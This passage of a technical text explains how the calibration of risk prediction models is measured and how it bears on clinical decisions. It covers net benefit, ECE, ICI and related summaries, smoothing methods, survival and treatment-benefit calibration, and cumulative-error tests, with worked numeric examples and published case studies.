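
A large improvement in calibration can add little net benefit, as it did for the ADNEX model. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX for their guidance on predictive AI, the average distance between its calibration curve and the diagonal fell from 9.4 percentage points to 1.4, but net benefit at the 10% threshold rose only from 0.443 to 0.444. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that 118 women moved from low to high risk, of whom 13 had cancer. Their event rate was therefore 11%, so close to the 10% threshold that the choice of surgery for these women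 made little difference to net benefit.

### What strong calibration adds

Recalibration can only change the treatment of everyone with the same prediction at once. A rule that uses the predictors themselves can do better, and the contribution of one treated person shows what the best such rule is. Suppose a rule treats people with some covariate patterns and not others. Its expected net benefit is the average over the whole population of

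d(x) · (p\*(x) − t)/(1 − t)

where d(x) is 1 for the patterns it treats and 0 for the rest. Each pattern's term depends only on the decision for that pattern, so one can choose the best decision for each separately. The term is positive when p\*(x) is above t and negative when it is below. No rule based on these predictors can therefore beat treating exactly the people with p\*(x) ≥ t. Doctors who have a strongly calibrated model can follow this rule at any threshold, because the model's predictions are the true risks.

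It also follows that a wrong model cannot have a higher expected net benefit than the correct one. In *The net reclassification index (NRI)*, Pepe, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015) contrast net benefit here with the NRI, a popular measure of how well a new marker moves patients up or down in risk. They prove that an incorrect risk function can give an uninformative marker a positive NRI.

In the four-group example, the true risks are 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and the moderately calibrated model predicts 20% for A and B and 60% for C and D. At a threshold of 25%, the results per 1,000 people are:

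| Who receives treatment | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 400 | 600 | 0.200 |
| Predicted risk of at least 25% (C and D) | 300 | 200 | 0.233 |
| True risk of at least 25% (B, C and D) | 375 | 375 | 0.250 |

The last two rows differ only because of group B, whose true risk of 30% justifies treatment but whose predicted risk of 20% does not. Treating group B adds 75 true positives and 175 false positives. Since three false positives offset one true positive at this threshold, the net gain is about 17 true positives per 1,000 people.

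At a threshold of 40%, both rules select C and D, so knowing the true risks would not improve the decisions. The model's individual predictions are as wrong as before, but none falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

Van Calster and colleagues compared the same three levels of calibration in their 2016 simulations. For the overfitted model of Example 9, they drew decision curves for the original predictions, a version recalibrated on 10 million patients, and the true risks. The original predictions were harmful at some thresholds. The recalibrated version was at least as good as both defaults at every threshold, and the true risks had the highest curve. They don't quantify the gaps between the curves, so the example confirms that strong calibration can improve decisions but gives little indication of how much it would improve them in practice.

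Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derived limits on this gain. They split the loss from using imperfect predictions into a part that recalibration removes and a part that remains because people with the same prediction have different true risks. Let V be the variance of the true risks among people with a calibrated prediction p. In units of net benefit, the remaining loss per person in this group is at most

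[√(V + (p − t)²) − |p − t|] / (2(1 − t))

In the four-group example, every true risk is 10 percentage points from its prediction, so V is 0.01 at predictions of both 20% and 60%. At t = 25%, the limit on the loss is 0.041 for people with a prediction of 20% and 0.009 for those with a prediction of 60%, and the actual losses are 0.033 and 0. Hidden differences in risk therefore matter most when the prediction is close to the threshold.

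The variance alone doesn't determine the loss. If one in five of the people with a prediction of 20% had a true risk of 0% and the rest had a true risk of 25%, V would still be 0.01. But knowing the true risks would then gain nothing, because 25% is the treatment threshold, where treatment is neither better nor worse than no treatment.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their formulas on hate-speech detection, using six pretrained language models, 14 datasets and 11 thresholds. Their estimate of the loss due to miscalibration at the threshold explained most of the variation in the gain from recalibration (r² = 0.88), while the standard measures of overall calibration error explained very little. More elaborate recalibration methods did no better than a simple one. Retraining the last layer of the model, or fitting a second model to its inputs and outputs, brought larger gains because they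 can separate cases that had the same prediction. Some of these methods needed far more computing time.

### Limits of the guarantee

A model can be safe by the standard of the non-harm proof and still be useless. A model that gives everyone in the four groups a risk of 40% is moderately calibrated. Doctors who follow it treat everyone at thresholds up to 40% and no one at higher thresholds. They would make the same decisions by choosing the better default without the model, so its net benefit always equals that default's.

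The guarantee also applies to expected values in the population where the model is calibrated. As Hoessly points out, in a particular sample a calibrated model can do worse than a default by chance, and a harmful model can appear safe.

Even in the right population, the guarantee covers only the average over everyone. An earlier version of Hoessly's paper, *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026), gives an example with 50 men and 50 women and a threshold of 50%:

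| Predicted risk | Men | True risk of these men | Women | True risk of these women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 40% | 40 | 90% |
| 20% | 40 | 10% | 10 | 60% |

The model is moderately calibrated because the event rate is 80% among people with a predicted risk of 80% and 20% among those with a predicted risk of 20%. Its net benefit is 0.30, compared with 0 for treating everyone or treating no one. But the ten men it selects for treatment have a risk of only 40%, and the ten women it leaves untreated have a risk of 60%. It would therefore be better to ignore the model and treat all the women and none of the men, which would achieve a net benefit of 0.34.

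## Measuring the distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal

Analysts usually measure a model's miscalibration by the distance between its calibration curve g(p) and the diagonal. They can't observe the curve directly, so they estimate g(p) from people whose predictions are close to p, and the estimate depends on which predictions they count as close.

### Bins

The simplest method is to sort people by predicted risk, divide them into bins, typically five or ten of equal size, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the event rate. In machine learning, the standard summary of this comparison is the expected calibration error:

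ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

Bin k contains nₖ of the n people, with event rate ȳₖ and average predicted risk p̄ₖ. For a classifier that picks one of many answers, the "event" is usually that the answer is correct, and the "risk" is the model's confidence in it.

Using too few bins can hide miscalibration. The four equal groups A, B, C and D from the earlier example have true risks of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. A new model predicts 15% for everyone in A and B and 70% for everyone in C and D. The event rates at these two predictions are 20% and 60%. With a separate bin for each prediction, the ECE is half of 0.05 plus half of 0.10, or 0.075. With everyone in one bin, the average prediction is 42.5% and the event rate is 40%, so the ECE falls to 0.025, which is the error in the mean risk. Merging bins can lower the ECE, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin, but it can never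 raise it.

With too many bins, the ECE mostly reflects chance. Suppose that all predictions are close to 20% and correct, and that each person has their own bin. One person in five has the event, so their outcome differs from the prediction by 0.8, while the outcomes of the other four differ by 0.2. The ECE is then about 0.32, even though the model is perfect.

According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method, binned or smoothed, can reliably estimate even the squared version of this error without assumptions about the curve. If the true event rate could jump up and down between neighbouring predictions, a single outcome of 0 or 1 at each prediction would not reveal the jumps.

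The choice of bins affects the ECE more in some cases than in others. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the confidence that language models report in their own answers. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the ECE differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. The reported values clustered on a few numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin boundary could move a large share of the answers into another bin. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares ways of recalibrating models that label the parts of an image. There, going from 20 to 50 bins changed most ECE values only slightly and did not change the ranking of the methods. Bins with equal numbers of cases avoid the nearly empty bins that equal-width ones can produce, and *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) reports that they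 give less biased estimates.

### Smooth curves

Medical statisticians mostly prefer a smooth curve. Austin and Steyerberg's impression in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics* (2019) is that the most common method is loess, or local regression. To estimate the curve's height at p, loess takes the people whose predictions are nearest to p (often the nearest 75% of the sample), gives the closest ones the most weight, and fits a line or parabola to their 0/1 outcomes. The estimate is the height of that line or parabola at p. Loess repeats this for each p. A narrower neighbourhood makes the curve more wiggly, and a wider one smooths away real bends, as with small and large bins.

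The logistic recalibration model used to estimate the calibration slope fits a straight line on the log-odds scale. Restricted cubic splines replace this line with cubic pieces that join smoothly at a few chosen points (knots) and continue as straight lines beyond the outermost knots. A generalized additive model also fits a smooth function within the regression, but it usually penalises wiggliness and estimates the penalty's strength from the data. Both logistic methods keep the estimated event rate between 0 and 1. Loess estimates can fall outside this range because loess treats the outcomes as ordinary numbers.

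Smoothing can be slow in very large samples, so *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, used 100 bins instead. Some statisticians avoid both by adding up the prediction errors.

### From a curve to a number

Let ĝ be the estimated curve and dᵢ = |ĝ(p̂ᵢ) − p̂ᵢ| its distance from the diagonal at person i's predicted risk. The common summaries are:

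- integrated calibration index: ICI = (1/n) · Σ dᵢ
- E50: the median of the dᵢ
- E90: their 90th percentile
- Emax: the largest dᵢ
- estimated calibration index: ECI = (100/n) · Σ dᵢ², or in a rescaled version Σ dᵢ² / Σ(p̂ᵢ − ȳ)², where ȳ is the overall event rate

Emax is the oldest of the absolute measures here. Frank Harrell proposed it and briefly suggested taking the average distance as well. His R package rms reports that average as Eavg. Austin and Steyerberg named the same measure the ICI and studied how it behaves. In the population, the ICI is the integral of |g(p) − p| weighted by how common each prediction is. The ECE is its binned counterpart.

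For the new model of the four groups, in percentages and percentage points:

| Group | True risk | Predicted risk | Event rate at that prediction | Distance of curve from diagonal | Error for the individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 20 |
| D | 70 | 70 | 60 | 10 | 0 |

The ICI is 0.075, the mean squared distance is 0.00625 and Emax is 0.10. The individual errors average 10 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the ICI, and are distributed differently across people. Each person in group D contributes a distance of 10 percentage points to the ICI, although the group's predictions are exactly right.

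Because ĝ depends only on predictions and outcomes, every summary is zero for the earlier model, which predicts 20% and 60%, even though every patient's predicted risk is wrong by 10 percentage points. In their guidance on predictive AI, Van Calster and colleagues list the ICI, ECI and ECE as "strictly proper", which they define as meaning that only the correct probabilities attain the best expected value. The four groups are a counterexample, and so is a model that predicts the overall event rate for everyone.

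The summaries also weight errors differently. Because the ICI averages over people, a large error in a range of risk predicted for few of them hardly affects it. E50 can be close to zero even if the curve is far from the diagonal for 40% of patients. The ECI squares the distances, so one person 10 points from the diagonal adds as much as four people at 5 points. Emax depends on a single point, often at the edge of the data, where the curve is estimated from few patients.

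None of these summaries shows the direction of the error, so Van Calster and colleagues recommend the plot and treat the summaries as optional. Comparing the ICI with the error in the mean risk recovers some of this information. The two are equal when the curve lies entirely on one side of the diagonal, and the ICI is larger when the curve crosses it. In the ADNEX validation, the ICI was 0.094 and the mean risk was too low by about 0.090, so nearly all of the distance was underestimation. In the four groups, the ICI is 0.075 and the error in the mean risk is 0.025, so errors in opposite directions largely cancel.

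The two versions of the ECI are easy to mix up. ADNEX had an ECI of 0.105 on the rescaled version. An example in the documentation of the CalibrationCurves package has an ECI three times as high (0.32) but an average distance half that of ADNEX (0.047). The example's ECI is evidently on the 0-to-100 scale, where ADNEX would have at least 0.88.

### Four models of death after a heart attack

Austin and Steyerberg applied the measures to four models that predict death within 30 days of admission for a heart attack. They developed the models using 33 predictors in 9,298 patients and checked them on 6,932 patients admitted a few years later. They found it hard to tell by eye which calibration curve was best. They estimated each curve with loess, with lowess (an older R function for the same kind of smoothing with different defaults) and with splines. The ICI, E50 and E90 below come from loess.

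| Model | ICI | E50 | E90 | Emax, loess | Emax, lowess | Emax, splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, straight-line effects | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.238 | 0.158 | 0.193 |
| Logistic regression, curved effects | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.227 | 0.148 | 0.195 |
| Random forest | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| Boosted trees | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.142 | 0.209 |

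The random forest has the worst ICI and by far the best Emax. The first logistic model's 24-point gap affected few patients. Below a predicted risk of 10%, its curve was never more than 1.2 points from the diagonal, and above 10%, nine in ten patients were within 6 points. The forest was moderately off for many more patients. For most uses, the ICI gives the more sensible ranking here, though a doctor who treats only the highest-risk patients might disagree.

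The choice of smoother changed Emax by as much as 8 points, but it changed no model's ICI by more than 0.003. These small changes in ICI still reversed the order of the two logistic models, whose ICIs were always nearly equal.

For comparison, Austin and Steyerberg ran the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, an older check that compares predicted and observed events in groups. It gave p-values below 0.005 for all four models. A reader would conclude that all four were miscalibrated but couldn't tell by how much.

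### How the measures respond to a known error

In a simulation the error is known, so one can see whether the summaries grow with it. Austin and Steyerberg generated outcomes from two formulas:

- quadratic: logit(p\*) = x + a₂x²
- interaction: logit(p\*) = x₁ + x₂ + a₃x₁x₂

The predictors followed standard normal distributions. For each formula, they fitted one logistic regression of the correct form and one that left out the last term, and checked both on new data. They varied the omitted coefficient over ten values from 0.1 to 1 and used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 people for development and the same number for validation. They ran each of the resulting 30 scenarios per formula 1,000 times with all three smoothers.

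Omitting the squared term makes the model rank some people in the wrong order. With a₂ = 0.5, someone with x = −1 has a true risk of 38% and someone with x = −3 has a true risk of 82%, but a model whose predictions rise steadily with x has to give the second person the lower prediction.

All four measures (ICI, E50, E90 and Emax) rose as the omitted coefficient grew. The average ICI reached roughly 0.14 in the quadratic case and 0.06 in the interaction case. For models of the correct form, the average ICI was roughly 0.01 to 0.03. It shrank towards zero with larger samples, and Emax fell the most of the four measures. Lowess generally gave the lowest values for these models and splines the highest, so ICIs from studies that used different smoothers are not strictly comparable.

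These averages combine the model's real miscalibration with noise in the estimated curve, and the noise pushes the estimated ICI upwards. In *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) adapted the design to calculate each model's true ICI exactly, developing every model on 1,000 people. In the quadratic case, the true ICI averaged 0.015 with a₂ = 0, 0.040 with a₂ = 0.25 and 0.080 with a₂ = 0.5. In the interaction case, it rose from 0.014 with no interaction to 0.057 with a₃ = 1. The models with an average true ICI of about 0.015 had the correct form, so their miscalibration came only from estimating two or three coefficients on 1,000 people.

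The ICI understates the error caused by omitting the interaction. In the quadratic case there is only one predictor, so people with the same prediction have the same x and the same true risk, and the curve shows every individual error. With two predictors, people with the same prediction can have different true risks. For example, a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 has the same total as one with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −1, so a model without the interaction, fitted to a large sample, gives them practically the same prediction. With a₃ = 1, their true risks are 73% and 27%. The curve averages over such people, and the ICI includes only the error that remains after their individual errors partly cancel.

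### Is there an acceptable value?

Austin and Steyerberg argue that no single ICI threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable calibration. They intended the measure mainly for comparing models, and a threshold for judging one model would depend on the clinical setting and the consequences of inaccurate predictions.

Differences in event rate are enough to rule out a universal limit on the ICI. An ICI of 0.01 means an average error of 1 percentage point, which is small when 40% of patients have the event. But when only 1% have it, a model that predicts zero risk for every patient has the same ICI.

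Palazón-Bru, Folgado-de la Rosa and colleagues (2017), in *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems*, show how easily a fixed limit on the ECI misleads. They looked for the smallest sample adequate to validate a score for death in intensive care, where 10.8% of patients died. They chose 640 patients, of whom 69 died, partly because the ECI was then below 1.25 on the scale from 0 to 100. But an ECI of 1.25 corresponds to a typical distance of 11 percentage points, as large as the death rate. A score that gave every patient a zero risk of death would have an ECI of 1.16 and meet the limit. However, they also inspected the calibration plots, and they warn that a low ECI is necessary but not sufficient for good calibration.

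The rescaled ECI handles this case, because it equals 1 for a model that predicts zero for everyone, however rare the event is. But it gives odd results when predictions hardly vary. If the event rate is 40%, it also equals 1 for a model that predicts 41% for everyone, and it is undefined (zero divided by zero) for a model that predicts 40% for everyone.

Even with the event rate fixed, the consequences of a given ICI can depend on the treatment threshold. Recalibrating the four-group model with predictions of 15% and 70% changes treatment only if the threshold is between 15% and 20% or between 60% and 70%. At a threshold of 40%, the miscalibration measured by its ICI of 0.075 does not affect treatment. Austin and Steyerberg suggest calculating the measures within a range of risks if only that range matters, and using net benefit to judge the effect on decisions.

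The ICI also depends on the mix of patients. If 90% of a hospital's patients came from A and B in equal numbers and 10% from C and D, the model's calibration curve would be the same there, but its ICI would be 0.055. To compare two studies, Austin and Steyerberg propose recalculating the ICI with one study's distribution of predictions as the standard, which requires the individual data from both.

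A low ICI alone is also a poor reason to choose a model. Austin, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)*, show that one can tune machine-learning models to minimise such measures. Tuning this way without checking discrimination could favour a model that gives everyone nearly the same risk.

### Survival, competing events and treatment benefit

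The summaries can be calculated from each person's predicted value and the corresponding point on the curve, so using them for other kinds of outcome only requires a way to estimate the curve.

In studies of ten-year risk, some patients leave before ten years are up, so nobody knows whether they would have had the event (censoring). Researchers can divide patients into groups by predicted risk and estimate each group's event rate by the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for how long each patient was observed. Austin, Harrell and van Klaveren (2020), in *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI) for survival models*, estimate a smooth curve instead. They model the hazard, the rate at which events occur among people still at risk, as a flexible function of the predicted risk, and use it to calculate the probability of the event by the chosen time. When the risk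 model had the wrong form, hazard regression tended to come closer to the true curve.

A competing event makes the event of interest impossible. In a study of death from heart disease, for example, death from cancer is a competing event. Kaplan–Meier estimates would overstate the risk, because they would treat patients who died of cancer as if they had left the study and might still die of heart disease. Austin, Putter and colleagues instead use a Fine–Gray model, a regression for the probability of one type of event when others can come first. Its only predictor is log(−log(1 − p̂)), entered through a spline. Each patient's fitted probability of the event by the chosen time serves as the "observed" risk, and the ICI is again the average distance between this risk and p̂.

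*Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* takes another route, which replaces each patient's outcome with a pseudo-value:

θᵢ = n·θ̂ − (n − 1)·θ̂₋ᵢ

Here θ̂ is the estimated event probability in the whole sample and θ̂₋ᵢ is the estimate without patient i. Without censoring, θ̂ is a proportion and θᵢ is the patient's own outcome, 0 or 1. With censoring, θᵢ is some other number, but one can smooth it against predicted risk in the same way.

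When patients come from several hospitals, a pooled curve can lie on the diagonal even though predicted risks are too high in one hospital and too low in another. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) notes that there is no commonly accepted method for such data and proposes three, including a regression in which calibration can vary between hospitals.

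Some models predict how much a treatment would lower a patient's risk. No patient is both treated and untreated, so this benefit has no observed outcome. *Estimating individualized treatment effects from randomized controlled trials* describes a common solution that uses a randomized trial. The analyst ranks the patients in each arm by predicted benefit and pairs treated with untreated patients who have similar predictions. The pair's observed benefit is the untreated patient's outcome minus the treated patient's, which can be 1, 0 or −1. Loess then gives a curve of observed against predicted benefit, and the curve's average distance from the diagonal is the "ICI for benefit". *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* defines the corresponding E50 and E90.

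These curves are much noisier than those for risk. If treatment lowers a risk from 25% to 20%, then 20% of pairs show a benefit of 1, 15% show a harm of 1 and 65% show no difference, while the average benefit is only 0.05. In *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects*, Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026) review alternatives that avoid pairing, such as comparing predicted and observed effects within quarters of the sample or fitting a separate risk model in each arm. They also point out that predictions of benefit can be calibrated when predictions of risk are not. For patients whose actual risks are 25% without treatment and 20% with it, a model that predicts 35% and 30% overestimates both risks by 10 percentage points but correctly predicts the benefit of 5 points.

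## Measuring miscalibration by adding up prediction errors

Unlike a calibration curve, a running total of prediction errors needs neither bins nor a smoother. Sort the validation sample from the lowest predicted risk to the highest, and add up outcome minus prediction, one person at a time. After k people, the total divided by the sample size is

C_k = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ), summed over the k people with the lowest predicted risks

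If the model is moderately calibrated, the errors at every level of predicted risk average zero, so the total should stay close to zero throughout. The summary measure is the furthest distance it strays:

C\* = max over k of |C_k|

### Reading the plot

Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, proposed plotting C_k against k/n, the share of the sample added so far. The slope over any stretch of the plot is the average error of the people in it. If the line rises by 0.01 over a fifth of the sample, the event rate among those people is 5 percentage points higher than their average predicted risk. The model overestimates risk where the line falls. The height at which a stretch begins is the accumulated error from people with lower predictions, so it doesn't measure error within the stretch. The end point, C_n, is the event rate minus the average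 predicted risk, which is the error in the mean.

An overfitted model's predictions are too extreme, so its line climbs and then descends. A model that underestimates everyone's risk has a line that climbs all the way.

One model predicts 15% for groups A and B, whose event rate is 20%, and 70% for C and D, whose event rate is 60%. Using expected errors in place of random ones, the first half of the population adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 to the running total. The second half adds 0.5 × (−0.10) = −0.050, bringing the total to −0.025. C\* is therefore 0.025, but the ICI is 0.075. The ICI adds the sizes of the two errors (0.025 + 0.050), whereas in the running total the early underestimation offsets half of the later overestimation.

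How much C\* understates the ICI depends on how often the calibration curve crosses the diagonal. If it never crosses, no errors cancel and the two are equal. If it crosses once and the average prediction is right, C\* is exactly half the ICI. With many crossings, C\* can be much smaller than the ICI. For example, if ten equally common bands of predicted risk have errors that alternate between +5 and −5 percentage points, the ICI is 0.05 but C\* is only 0.005, because each negative error cancels the positive one before it.

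In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) call C\* the "ECCE-MAD". They also study the "ECCE-R", which is the highest point of the line minus the lowest, including the starting point at zero. This range equals the largest total error over any run of consecutive people. For the four groups it is 0.05, which comes from groups C and D.

Like the ICI, both measures miss errors that cancel among people with the same prediction.

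### When is the drift more than chance?

Even a perfect model's total wanders, and a random walk can look as if it has a direction. Tygert warns readers against seeing miscalibration in short runs, and draws a triangle at the origin whose height is the standard deviation of the end point under perfect calibration, √T/n, where

T = Σ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ)

Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, turn the running total into a formal test. They rescale both axes of the plot:

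- time: tᵢ = (1/T) · Σ p̂ⱼ(1 − p̂ⱼ), summed over the first i people
- location: Sᵢ = (1/√T) · Σ (yⱼ − p̂ⱼ), summed over the same people

Under moderate calibration, a person with a predicted risk of 20% adds 0.8 to the sum of errors with probability 20% and subtracts 0.2 with probability 80%. Each step has mean zero, whatever the earlier steps were, and variance p̂(1 − p̂), which is 0.16 here. The sum of many small independent steps is approximately normal, and so is the change over any stretch of the path that contains many steps. Brownian motion is the continuous random path with these properties, in which the variance of each change equals the time elapsed.

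The match holds everywhere only if the time axis advances in proportion to the variance. A person with a predicted risk of 50% adds almost 13 times as much variance as one with a predicted risk of 2%, so that person must also take up almost 13 times as much of the axis. On Tygert's original axis, where each person takes up the same amount, the path of a perfect model fluctuates less at low risks than near 50%.

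The Brownian-motion test uses the largest value of |Sᵢ|, called S\*, which equals n·C\*/√T. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues had already derived its large-sample distribution. For a moderately calibrated model, S\* averages about 1.25 and exceeds 2.24 5% of the time.

### The bridge test

Sadatsafavi and Petkau's own test separates the error in the mean from the rest. The end point Sₙ is a z-score for mean calibration. To examine what remains, they draw a straight line from the start of the path to its end and take the largest distance from it:

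B\* = max over i of |Sᵢ − tᵢ·Sₙ|

Subtracting this line from a Brownian path W(t) gives a "Brownian bridge", which starts and ends at zero. The bridge is independent of the end point W(1), because the covariance of W(t) − t·W(1) with W(1) is t − t = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The bridge and the end point therefore give independent p-values. In large samples from a calibrated model, B\* follows the Kolmogorov distribution, which is also used in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and exceeds 1.36 with probability 5%. Fisher's method combines the two p-values by comparing −2(log p₁ + log p₂) with a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom.

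Sadatsafavi and Petkau show that, with unlimited data and continuous predictions, only a moderately calibrated model passes both parts. The bridge part alone misses errors proportional to p̂(1 − p̂), because they produce a straight line on the rescaled plot. Shifting all predictions slightly on the log-odds scale causes almost exactly such errors. In the tutorial for cumulcalib, the R package that implements the tests, multiplying a well-calibrated model's predicted odds by 0.75 gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for the mean part and 0.20 for the bridge part.

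### Simulations

To see how often the tests wrongly reject calibrated models, Sadatsafavi and Petkau simulated such models with three different average risks and samples of 50, 100, 250 and 1,000 people, 10,000 times each. Both tests should reject 5% of these models. The rate was between 4.5% and 5.5% only in samples of 250 or more, and in smaller samples the tests tended to reject too rarely. As a rough rule, they suggest that T should be at least 30. That requires only 120 people if all predictions are near 50%, but about 3,000 if they are near 1%. With less data, an analyst can find the distribution of the test statistics by simulating outcomes from the predicted risks.

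They then measured how often the tests detected miscalibrated models, using 2,500 simulated samples per scenario, each with 100 to 1,000 people. When they shifted and stretched the predictions on the log-odds scale, a likelihood-ratio test of the calibration intercept and slope had the most power, as expected, because it is designed to detect these errors. The bridge test had more power than the Brownian-motion test in almost all scenarios. When the errors bent the calibration curve in other ways, the likelihood-ratio test could have low power, and the bridge test again usually had more power than the Brownian-motion test.

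The exception in both sets was a pure shift in the log odds. In that case the bridge part contributes only noise, and combining it with the mean part by Fisher's method reduces power. If the bridge part has a p-value of 0.5, the mean part's p-value must be about 0.017 for the combined p-value to reach 0.05.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues have extended the tests to predicted treatment benefit in randomized trials. They sort patients by predicted benefit. After each patient, they subtract the event rate among the treated patients so far from the rate among the untreated, and multiply the difference by the total number of patients so far. They compare the result with the sum of the predicted benefits, which avoids pairing patients. In 32 scenarios with calibrated predictions and 500 or 5,000 patients, four versions of the test rejected between 4.3% and 5.2% of the time. Two of the versions use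 the model's predictions of risk without treatment, and they reject too often if those predictions are wrong. The other two don't use these predictions, but their theoretical basis is only approximate.

### Two models of death after a heart attack

Sadatsafavi and Petkau's case study uses data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs. They fitted a logistic regression for death within 30 days to all 17,796 patients from outside the United States, and the same regression to a random 500 of them. Predictors included age, blood pressure and heart rate. They tested both models on the 23,034 American patients, 6.8% of whom died. The AUROCs were almost the same, 0.814 and 0.810.

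| | Model from 17,796 patients | Model from 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| C\* | 0.0020 | 0.0042 |
| Brownian-motion test | S\* = 1.30, p = 0.39 | S\* = 2.82, p = 0.010 |
| Error in the mean, Cₙ | −0.0016 (p = 0.31) | −0.0010 (p = 0.49) |
| Bridge part | B\* = 1.03, p = 0.24 | B\* = 3.34, p < 0.001 |
| Combined bridge test | p = 0.27 | p < 0.001 |

A perfectly calibrated model would have an average C\* of about 0.0019 in a sample like this, so the larger model's 0.0020 is about what chance alone would produce. The smaller model's line has the hill shape of overfitting and peaks at a predicted risk of 23%. The model underestimated risk by an average of 0.4 percentage points below that peak and overestimated it by 8.6 points above it. These figures imply that only about 6% of patients were above the peak. The slopes of the plot show that the predictions were nearly right for most patients and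 badly wrong for the few at highest predicted risk, which a doctor would want to know and which neither the p-value nor C\* shows.

The exact numbers also depend on which 500 patients the model is developed on. The cumulcalib tutorial repeats the analysis with another random sample of 500 and gets a C\* of 0.0083, with the peak at a predicted risk of 11%.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau don't want analysts to treat the p-value as a final judgment on a model. They consider testing most relevant when calibration is a realistic possibility, for example in a new sample from the development population or after recalibration. The theory treats the predictions as fixed, so a test on the same data used for recalibration is only approximate. On a logistic regression's own development data, maximum likelihood forces Sₙ to zero, so only B\* can reveal a missing interaction or curved effect, and only if the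 omission bends the calibration curve.

### Bins, smoothers and running totals

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that running totals should replace binned measures. They prove that the ECE has a "noise floor" above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model, if the analyst narrows the bins as the sample grows so that the number of people in each bin stays limited. With 16 people per bin and predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, this floor is about 0.08, however large the sample. In their simulations with bins of 16, the ECE hardly distinguished calibrated data from miscalibrated data, whereas C\* fell towards zero for the calibrated data and levelled off above zero for the miscalibrated data.

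The proof is a stronger argument against narrow bins than against bins in general. If the number of bins is fixed at ten, the noise vanishes as the sample grows, but errors that cancel within a bin still go undetected. By contrast, in a large enough sample C\* stays above zero for any calibration curve that departs from the diagonal, though it can be very small.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' largest real example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs. The prediction is a neural network's confidence in its own answer. For single categories of about 1,300 images, such as wild boar or sunglasses, the ECE varied greatly with the number of bins. For the whole collection it was fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 bins, and they accept that binned measures may be adequate there. C\* for the whole collection was 0.033, which is 112 times √T/n, the standard deviation of the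 end point under perfect calibration. The miscalibration was therefore beyond doubt, but modest.

Smoothing also has advantages. A smooth curve directly shows the event rate at a predicted risk of 20%, whereas on a cumulative plot the reader has to judge a slope. Smoothing's main assumption is that people with similar predictions have similar event rates, which is reasonable for most medical models, and errors at different risks don't cancel in the ICI. In Tygert's examples, conventional binned plots worked well with 1,000 or 10,000 observations but became hard to read with 100. Tygert acknowledges that the choice may be "a matter of convenience and personal preference", and Sadatsafavi and Petkau recommend using their methods alongside calibration curves.

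### What a small total guarantees for decisions

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, study the population version of the range, which they call cutoff calibration error. They prove that it limits how much a decision-maker can gain from recalibration, provided that the recalibration keeps the predictions in order. In units of net benefit at threshold t, the gain is at most

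2 · (cutoff calibration error) / (1 − t)

For the four-group model with predictions of 15% and 70%, the cutoff calibration error is 0.05. At a threshold of 65%, doctors who follow the model treat groups C and D, whose event rate is 60%. Recalibration would stop this treatment and raise net benefit by 0.071, well below the limit of 0.286.

Rossellini and colleagues also prove that the sample value is close to the population value for any model and any population, but their bound is very loose. With 10,000 people, it guarantees with 95% probability only that the two values differ by less than 0.22, which is far more than most models' miscalibration. For a calibrated model, the Brownian-motion theory gives an average range of at most 0.008 in a sample of that size.

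Keeping the predictions in order seems a mild condition. As Rossellini and colleagues point out, nobody would carry an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. The condition does exclude gains from correcting a calibration curve that goes up and down. But an overfitted model's curve usually still rises, so recalibration that preserves the order can correct it. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore go too far in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* when they object that the condition covers only predictions that are systematically too high or too low, and ignores over- and underconfidence.

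Bairaktari and colleagues bound those gains by changing how people use the predictions. If decision-makers round each prediction down to a grid and act on the rounded value, the gain from any recalibration, whether or not it preserves the order of the predictions, is at most twice the ECE of the rounded predictions. The best number of grid steps grows with the cube root of the sample size, which suggests around 10 for 1,000 people and 20 for 8,000. However, chance error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), more slowly than the n^(−1/2) rate for running totals. They also propose a measure with soft bin boundaries that keeps the guarantee and comes close to the best possible rate.

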